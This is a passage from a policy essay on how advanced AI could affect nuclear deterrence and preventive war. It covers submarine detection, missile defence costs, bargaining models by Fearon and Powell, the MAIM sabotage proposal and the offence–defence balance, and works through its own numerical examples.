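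States guard against a single failure that would expose all their nuclear weapons by keeping different kinds of forces. A sensor that exposed submarines would not expose missile trucks in a forest. Britain lacks this protection because its nuclear force consists only of submarines, usually with just one on patrol. In the radical case, even a varied force might be less safe than it looks, since the same AI could design underwater sensors, sort satellite images and search for flaws in military software.

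### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar used to look for faint wakes on the surface. But *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) finds no available evidence that such radar can reliably track missile submarines moving slowly at great depth in the open ocean.

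Any detector also has to separate submarines from background noise. If a network makes a million checks an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 10,000 checks, it produces 100 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real submarines. Better algorithms improve this trade-off, but Stefanick argues that they cannot remove it.

A submarine can also move into water the searcher has already covered. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding it after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. The chance is 63 per cent after one sweep's worth of searching and 95 per cent after three. Reaching the 99.9 per cent in the table takes almost seven, and the searcher must meanwhile keep following every submarine already found.

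American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home in bastions, areas where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. Sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near an enemy's, so Stefanick expects new technology to help protect submarines before it helps anyone hunt them far away. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

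Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, similarly concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The only real improvement he found comes from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, and he calls that improvement evolutionary.

Others are less confident. Graham and Singer's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese network with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that underwater drones are cheap and adaptable enough for their designers to stay ahead of the measures that protect crewed submarines.

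These forecasts could fail if research sped up tenfold from 2030, as Pruet and colleagues imagine in their example of submarine detection. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. According to Generous and colleagues, it began building the first in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and intends to use the class until late in the century. In the example, before the last submarine makes its first patrol, detection science is already fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

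At that pace, 20 years of ordinary research would take two. Stefanick's forecast would still offer some reassurance, because much of it depends on the opacity of seawater and the noise of the ocean rather than on how quickly engineers invent sensors. Faster research would not change those physical limits, and Pruet and colleagues do not identify a sensor that would overcome them. AI could also speed up work on decoys and on drones that escort submarines, both of which a navy could add to its fleet without replacing its submarines.

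### Mobile launchers and accurate warheads

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide under bridges or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. Half an hour after it was last located, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is only 314 square kilometres. An attacker would cover the area with nuclear warheads, so even a modest reduction in the time between locating the truck and striking it would mean far fewer warheads were needed.

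AI could reduce the delay by sorting through satellite images faster than analysts can. Winter-Levy accepts that AI is well suited to this kind of pattern recognition. But the missile's flight adds to the delay, and the defender has cheap remedies. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker must search, at least where there are enough roads. Nets over the roads and dummy trucks also help, and none of these requires advanced AI. In a crisis, the defender could attack the satellites themselves. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND's Edward Geist, who thinks that "fog of war machines" could also protect nuclear forces.

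Missile silos are easy to find but hard to destroy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy was weakening silos' protection, while better sensors were weakening concealment. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so a missile that lands twice as close can destroy the same silo with an eighth of the yield.

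Smaller explosions would also produce less fallout. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, draws on Lieber and Press to suggest that an attack on another country's nuclear forces might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one moral restraint on leaders. But greater accuracy would not help an attacker find submarines, and a government that expected to lose its silos could launch their missiles on warning, before the attacker's warheads arrived.

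### How large a missile shield would have to be

An attacker with a good missile defence would not need to destroy every weapon on the ground. Missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia or China and the United States, and they can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Space has no air to slow the lighter decoys, so they travel alongside the real warheads.

Golden Dome, the planned American shield, would include satellites that attack missiles in the first few minutes of flight. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with broadly the capabilities President Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the system would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. It would need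 so many because satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, and most would be too far from the missiles at any moment. Each would last five years, so the country would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year. The CBO calls this design "one illustrative approach", according to Hussein (2026), and a different design could cost more or less.

The satellites would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each missile they could engage. If that cost rose in proportion to the number of missiles, and a rival could add a missile for $100 million, the defender would have to cut the shield's cost by a factor of 720 to match the rival's spending.

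Pimpale thinks AI could reverse such ratios by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of aerospace equipment is intellectual labour. But at the two launch companies he examines, the direct cost of products and services is 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research, sales and administration account for the rest. If AI did all the research, sales and administration for nothing, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale also expects savings on components and production, but a 720-fold reduction would require something closer to Drexler's implementation capacity, or interceptors good enough to need far fewer satellites. The rival's missiles would also have to stay expensive.

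Lamb and Grego (2026) conclude that the Golden Dome missile shield is technologically and financially infeasible. Defense One (2026) reports that stopping any number of missiles launched from anywhere would take tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that the shield could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection.

A missile defense that could stop only ten missiles would be more useful after a first strike. Ten missiles are a tiny part of Russia's arsenal, but they might be most of what survived. Even then, a single surviving Borei-class submarine would carry 16 missiles, more than the defense could stop.

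A rival could also avoid the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take a roundabout route past defences. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes Burevestnik partly as a hedge against future missile defences, although experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. AI might help border guards find them, but before attacking, the enemy would need to be sure that the guards had found every bomb.

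### Attacks on the chain of command

An attacker might try to keep the order to retaliate from reaching nuclear forces. The American network for commanding nuclear weapons includes more than 150 systems, among them warning satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken such networks, and the hardest to assess. An attacker that delayed the order by an hour might have time to destroy more launchers. Defenders can disconnect vital systems from outside networks, keep separate systems with different software, and use AI to find and repair flaws first. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a rival that found the malware might conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning.

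Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker states that are losing ground might find such automation attractive. It would make retaliation harder to prevent but could turn a technical fault into a war.

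The United States is modernising its nuclear command network, and Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI could improve how the network processes and checks warnings of an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that countries are bringing AI into nuclear systems before they have the safeguards to manage it, and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear state.

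### Where the experts disagree

| Author | Could one side disarm another? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Very unlikely, even with superintelligence | Thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, and many other ways to deliver a bomb |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Unlikely, unless AI advances faster than rivals adapt | The attacker needs near certainty, while many countermeasures are simple |
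| Lieber and Press | Easier than during the Cold War | Accuracy weakens silos, and sensors weaken concealment |
| Pimpale | Possible for a state with a large AI lead | Cheap design and production let the attacker outspend the defender |

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Many academics think an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would still be a disaster, because the rest could devastate the United States. American policymakers have long also sought "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, a 0.9 chance of finding each submarine is already valuable, even though at least one would usually survive. AI might therefore change American war plans long before it made a splendid first strike possible.

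The other main disagreement is about speed. In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker's costs for satellites and interceptors fall while the defender's costs stay the same. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to respond in time, partly because the attacker's new satellites and sensors would be visible, but they accept that very rapid progress could create a dangerous period before the defender adapted. In a milder precedent, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even so, the US Navy never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

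The case for continued deterrence is stronger for a state with varied, well-hidden forces and time to respond. Pimpale shows how an attacker might meet each requirement separately, but not how it could be confident of meeting them all on the same day. A country with one submarine on patrol, or a few dozen missiles in known places, has a much smaller margin of safety.

### Why a false alarm about deterrence could cause a war

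A government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent may behave much as it would if the belief were true. Suppose its radars report an incoming attack, and *p* is the probability that the report is correct. Let *N* be the harm from launching in response to a false alarm, and *L* the additional harm from waiting if the attack is real. Launching looks better than waiting only if *p* is greater than

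N/(N + L)

If the government trusts its submarines to survive, the loss from waiting, *L*, is close to zero, and it can wait even if radar shows an incoming attack. If it thinks waiting would leave it unable to retaliate, and considers that loss a ninth as bad as an accidental nuclear war, it would launch once it was 90 per cent sure it was under attack. If it considered the two equally bad, it would launch at 50 per cent. This calculation depends only on the government's beliefs, so a rumour about a new sensor could lower the threshold as much as a real sensor would.

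Fear would also change what governments did before a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as disarming strikes become more feasible, all nuclear powers must assume that their forces are at greater risk. They might build more warheads, drive mobile launchers faster or let junior commanders order a launch. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of accidents or further arms racing. A rival might also misread some of these steps. If Russia launched Burevestnik missiles early to keep them safe, the United States could take this as preparation for an attack.

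The RAND and Perry World House papers differ on how to reduce this danger. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the risk to be greatest during a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and argues that faster, more open development could give governments a shared understanding of what AI can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and a state that expects to lose its deterrent may feel it must strike first. In the AI Prospects essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler likewise warns that a state that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might turn to nuclear weapons.

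Openness between rivals would ease fears about hardware more than fears about improvements in AI. A state can count its rival's satellites and watch for new missile defences, but it may not notice when the rival's AI gets much better at interpreting data the rival already collects. Even a willing rival could not easily prove that no such improvement had happened.

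## Expected shifts in power and the temptation to strike first

War destroys lives, money and equipment, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. A government that feared its rival's growing AI capability could negotiate instead of attacking. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why even rational leaders fail to reach such settlements.

### Private information

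In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both would rather accept any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 than fight. The cost of war creates this range of acceptable deals.

The range of acceptable deals can vanish if each side knows something the other does not. If both sides are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. No deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent.

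Two states that disagree about who would win a war could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong one may want to hide a weapon that works best as a surprise. In 1904 the Russian government was almost certain it could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

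AI would make such secrets easier to keep. A general can show a foreign attaché a new tank, but to prove that a model can find flaws in the attaché's air defence network, the general might have to reveal the flaws, which the attaché's country would then fix.

### The commitment problem

States can also fight when neither has any secrets. Suppose two states, one of them declining relative to the other, divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 in the next period. If they fought now, the declining state would win with probability 0.7, and the winner would keep both prizes. Fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.2, win or lose. Its expected payoff from war is therefore 0.7 × 2 − 0.2, or 1.2.

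By the next period, the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.1. Fighting for the second prize would then be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so its rival could keep that whole prize without provoking a war. The most the rival can credibly offer is therefore all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Fighting now is worth more than that to the declining state, so it attacks.

A better deal would give the declining state all of today's prize and 0.3 of tomorrow's, for a total of 1.3. The rival would get 0.7, compared with 0.4 from a war that also cost it 0.2. But nobody can make the rival hand over the 0.3 once it is strong.

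If AI makes the second prize a thousand times larger, the problem gets much worse.

| Second prize | War now | Best credible peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 × 1,001 − 0.2 = 700.5 | 1 + (0.1 × 1,000 − 0.2) = 100.8 |

The declining state can now expect something in the next period, because even a one-in-ten chance of winning 1,000 is worth fighting for. But today's prize is now too small to work as a bribe. Drexler expects abundance to make states more cautious. It did in the earlier calculations, because a state that held back could count on a large share of the growth, but the declining state cannot count on that here.

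A guarantee of future shares would solve the problem, though in this example it would have to cover about 70 per cent of the second prize. War might also destroy what the states were fighting over. When the second prize is 1, war stops being worthwhile if it would destroy more than 29 per cent of that prize, and the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent when the prize is 1,000. A nuclear war might destroy that much, but a war that burned down some chip factories would mostly delay the growth.

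The temptation to attack is also weaker if extra wealth is worth little to the state. Suppose the winner ends up with both prizes and the loser with 0.05. Under the logarithmic measure that Drexler uses, war is worth as much to the declining state as receiving 0.66 for certain when the second prize is 1, so it prefers peace. When the second prize is 1,000, war is worth as much as receiving 51 for certain, and the state attacks unless it is guaranteed about 5 per cent of the later prize. If the value of extra wealth falls faster, as in the −1/*q* measure used earlier, war is worth only about 0.17 even with the larger prize, and the state stays at peace without a guarantee.

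Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general rule behind such cases. War follows when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version, the states are very patient and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps the surplus. If *Δ* is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of everything that war would destroy, it attacks when

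*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*

For a fall from 0.7 to 0.1 in one period, this means war unless fighting would destroy more than 37.5 per cent of everything. If the same fall came in six steps of 0.1, one per period, the threshold would be 9 per cent. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size.

In this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. Fearon gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of Gulf oil would have given it great bargaining power. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

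Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, because that can save it from attack. In the 18th and 19th centuries, states that won territory sometimes compensated their rivals for this reason. The equivalent for AI would be to share models or chips with a rival, which is the opposite of current American policy. Effective export controls make the expected shift larger, and a government that relies on them should consider what its rival might do before the shift is complete.

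### Dominance by force

The largest shift anyone expects from AI is a decisive strategic advantage, which a state might win by force rather than by outgrowing the others. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could give a state much better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. They think the ability to keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon.

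In the example above, such an advantage would reduce the declining state's later chance from 0.1 to roughly zero. Well-hidden nuclear forces would probably prevent such a complete shift, so a nuclear state would have much less reason to act early than a state that expected to lose its independence.

As with a false alarm about deterrence, leaders need only expect such a shift to be tempted to strike.

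### When uncertainty restrains, and when it provokes

Drexler argues that nobody will be able to predict shifts in power with confidence. His essay in AI Prospects describes several layers of uncertainty that he expects to last. Experts disagree even about what current AI can do, and new algorithms keep invalidating forecasts based on computing power. Automated research will speed up progress and make its direction harder to predict. States do not know what their rivals have discovered or stolen. For example, Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation were inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone noticed. States also cannot be sure how much they will know about their rivals later, since a breakthrough in surveillance might suddenly reveal what had been hidden.

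He concludes that no state can be confident of winning an AI race or a war fought with weapons that do not yet exist, and that all states therefore have a reason to prefer cooperation.

Fearon's model only partly supports the idea that shared uncertainty about who would win a war restrains states. If two states agree that the outcome is a coin toss, the range of deals acceptable to both is as wide as if they agreed that one side had a 90 per cent chance of winning, because its width always equals their combined costs of war. Shared uncertainty therefore adds no restraint for states that value a gamble at its average result. It does add restraint for leaders who hate to gamble with their country's survival, and Fearon thinks most leaders do. He adds that weapons that make total victory or defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, can discourage such leaders from fighting.

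Uncertainty about the future can also ease the commitment problem. In the two-period example, suppose the state's later chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. With a second prize of 1, peace is worth up to 1.35 and war 1.2, so the state can wait. With a second prize of 1,000, peace is worth about 501 and war about 700, so it attacks. It would hold back, by a small margin, if its chance of winning today were only 0.5, the same as its average chance later. Drexler's argument therefore depends on states being unsure of the present balance as well as the future one, because a state that is confident of winning now but unsure about later has a reason to attack now.

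Some of Drexler's layers also involve information that one side has and the other lacks, which Fearon identifies as a cause of war.

| What is uncertain | Who knows more | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the next generation of AI will make possible | Nobody | Restraint, if leaders dislike gambling |
| Which state will be ahead in ten years | Nobody | Restraint, unless one state is confident now |
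| Whose networks have been secretly penetrated | The intruder | The intruder may be confident while its victim refuses to compromise |
| How close a laboratory is to a breakthrough | The laboratory's government | Bluffing, spying and pressure to strike early |

Drexler recognises the risk of misjudgement and expects soldiers, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians to interpret the same evidence differently, even within one government. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

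Drexler also thinks ending the uncertainty could be dangerous. He writes that one side's confidence in winning "could itself create existential risk", since the loser might turn to nuclear weapons. Powell makes a similar point about the 1930s. While the British government was unsure what Hitler wanted, it kept making concessions. War came after the government grew more certain that no concession would satisfy him. Better information can prevent a war between states that would both accept a deal, but a state can also learn from it that no acceptable deal exists.

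### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, tries to use the danger that Drexler describes as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The three argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into dominance, by covert interference at first and by physical attack if necessary. Since every government knows this, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

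The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. It avoids the commitment problem because the weaker state can stop the shift in power before it happens and does not have to trust the stronger one's promises. If the sabotage stayed limited, it would also do far less damage than a war.

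Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect this standoff to stay stable on its own. They recommend that governments tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Their main red line (an act that would trigger sabotage) is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research fully autonomously.

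*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the proposal's claim that states are already in this situation from its claim that they should try to make it more stable. A critic can reject either claim without rejecting the other.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the reasoning but doubts that states could observe rival AI projects well enough to act on it. He notes that chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms are not. This is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it, or come from any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying on a project is hard to distinguish from stealing its results, so it could itself raise tensions.

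Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one large project in 20 is such a bid, and analysts flag 90 per cent of the bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would then be real bids. Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a race to superintelligence, and attacking. He also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike on suspicion and so tries to strike first.

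Critics have also attacked the red line. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that red lines in AI are unclear and attacks are hard to attribute. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that nobody could monitor red lines and that threats to enforce them might not be credible. The automation of AI research is also gradual, and a rival could not check figures such as Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research led by its own model. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond.

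Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but a cyberattack on a power grid is easy to notice, and an ambiguous threat is harder to use when the forbidden act is invisible.

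Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues raised a more basic objection. A state would lose its AI programme whether it obeyed the threat or defied it and suffered sabotage, so it might as well keep building. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and might choose a less provocative method of research instead. Defiance would at least reveal the state's intentions. These drawbacks are real, but they would slow a determined state rather than stop it.

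Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for escalation risks that come with any race to superintelligence. States could attack prematurely on bad intelligence with or without a named policy, they say, and agreed warnings might make such attacks less likely. They are right that the temptation to strike first exists without the doctrine. But they also hope that norms will shift until governments accept sabotage as self-defence, and a government that expected little blame for an attack would need less evidence before ordering one.

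They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 makes that comparison worrying. In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Russia and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Research on earlier preventive wars shows that the risk of attack depends heavily on whether rivals can see a state arming. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the shifts in power large and fast enough to cause war usually come from deliberate arming, such as building a nuclear bomb. If others can see the programme, the threat of attack may persuade a state not to start it. Otherwise, a state may try in secret, and others may attack a programme that does not exist, as the United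 States did in Iraq in 2003. MAIM would therefore be stabilising if rivals could see each other's AI programmes and dangerous if they could not, and AI research is now closer to the hidden case.

### Root's games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, each country can cooperate or sabotage the other, and the payoffs represent economic growth. Combined growth is highest if both cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both sabotage. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure, with the American payoff first.

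| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Root then adds the possibility that a breakthrough yields a "wonder weapon", lets the players meet repeatedly, and allows pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because players often cooperate when cheating can be punished in the next round. Fearon's paper offers a possible reason in its example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Future meetings do not protect them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. A wonder weapon could end the game in the same way.

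Cooperation becomes possible in Root's models when the players also face cumulative risks from misuse, from AI that escapes its developers' control, or from the spread of dangerous systems. In the invented payoffs, sabotage gains a state 1, whatever the other does. Suppose each state that sabotages also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would hurt both. If each state would lose more than 50 in the disaster, the expected loss from sabotage exceeds the gain, and both do better to cooperate.

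Fear of catastrophe restrains a state only if its own restraint reduces the danger. If one reckless state creates the whole risk, a state that expects its rival to be reckless does better by being reckless too, because it faces the same risk either way and might gain the extra payoff of 1. Both states could still cooperate, but only if each trusted the other to do so. Fear of catastrophe therefore helps most when the risk comes from many separate acts, such as the release of dangerous models, and least when the outcome for everyone depends on what the first state to succeed builds.

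### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster race to AGI by comparing the uncertain years before AGI to the early nuclear age. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps argues that a shorter period of ambiguity would leave less time for such crises.

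She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or to sanctions. If several governments used compatible simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences. In her proposal, states and companies would build their own simulators but share some testing methods and assumptions.

Her argument depends on moderate openness, enough for governments to see test results and the scale of training even if the models stay secret. She grants that a state may lose by opening up when its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. A simulator would not solve this problem, because governments would leave the facts that decide a war out of a shared simulation.

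Speed also affects the two causes of war differently. If governments can observe progress, a faster race shortens the time in which they can misjudge one another. But it also makes the commitment problem worse, because the same shift in power happens in fewer years. By Powell's formula, a loss of 0.6 in one period is much more dangerous than six losses of 0.1. Kreps's case is strongest if the leading states would reach AGI at about the same time, because a fast race would then shift little power between them. If one state would get there well before its rival, a faster race makes the rival's position more desperate.

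Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short even if nobody rushes, and governments will have little time to build the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

### How likely a preventive attack is

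In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the absolute probability of war to be low. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The two-period example suggests a reason. A state that is behind usually has poor odds already. If its chance of winning today is 0.3 and the second-period prize is 1, war is worth only 0.4, which is less than it can get in peace. A state with a monopoly has good odds now but expects them to worsen as others catch up, so it has more to gain from acting early. But if the second-period prize is 1,000, war is worth about 300 even to the weaker state, and peace about 101. The finding is therefore more reassuring if leaders expect AGI to be useful than if they expect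 it to transform everything.

History gives some support to the low estimate. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and let it lapse without attacking the Soviet Union, although some Americans urged a strike.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is less optimistic. It applies Fearon's two causes to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of the commitment problem. The newsletter Import AI sums up RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It adds that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also persuade them to attack.

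American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote in 2026 that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the US government should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on data centres, while weighing the risk of escalation. CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. A state planning to attack in the second phase might then do so in the first, when an attack was unnecessary, or in the third, when it was too late.

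Others at RAND would rather reduce the temptation to strike first than manage the threats. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Kreps, lists three ways to avert an attack on AI projects: protect them so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival so that it has less reason to attack. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection can provoke an attack, because a rival that sees a project becoming impossible to sabotage may decide to strike while it still can.

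*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever leads it, by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter new weapons quickly.

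Resilience reduces the danger because a state that could cope with being behind has less to fear from a rival's lead. In the two-period example with a second prize of 1, the declining state would keep the peace if its later chance of winning were at least 0.4 instead of 0.1. With a second prize of 1,000, that chance would have to stay at almost 0.7, so even a small decline could give the state a reason to strike first.

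## Whether states could rely on defence and check each other's promises

A state that could protect itself even after falling behind would have much less reason to strike first. How easily it could do so depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

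### Jervis's four cases

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm, and may strike first | States still alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly safe at once |
| Rivals can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions by buying only defences, but an aggressor still has the edge | The most stable case |

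Jervis suggested measuring the balance between attack and defence by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the figure is $1.25 and two states each have $100 billion worth of forces that can serve either purpose, each wants $125 billion worth. Once both have that, each wants about $156 billion, then about $195 billion, and so on. If the figure is 80 cents, each needs only $80 billion and both could make cuts. If attack and defence require different equipment, two peaceful states can avoid the spiral even at $1.25, because neither has to buy anything that threatens the other.

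Governments' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence also matter. In 1914 many European leaders thought attackers had the advantage and hurried to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns soon stopped their armies.

Drexler writes in a note to *Coercive Cooperation* that AI could move the world from Jervis's most dangerous case to his most stable one. Verification systems would let states tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and AI would design defences that protect one state without threatening others. The main obstacles would then be institutional, not technical.

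### When extra investment helps the attacker first

AI could greatly increase how much both sides invest in attack and defence, which can shift the advantage between attackers and defenders even if neither side gets a better weapon. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides often helps attackers when the totals are small and defenders when they are large. For example, when the defender's army is too small to cover a long border, equal growth in both armies lets the invader send more troops through the gaps. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops to close them.

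Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to flaws in software. In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender have the same chance of finding each one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender misses.

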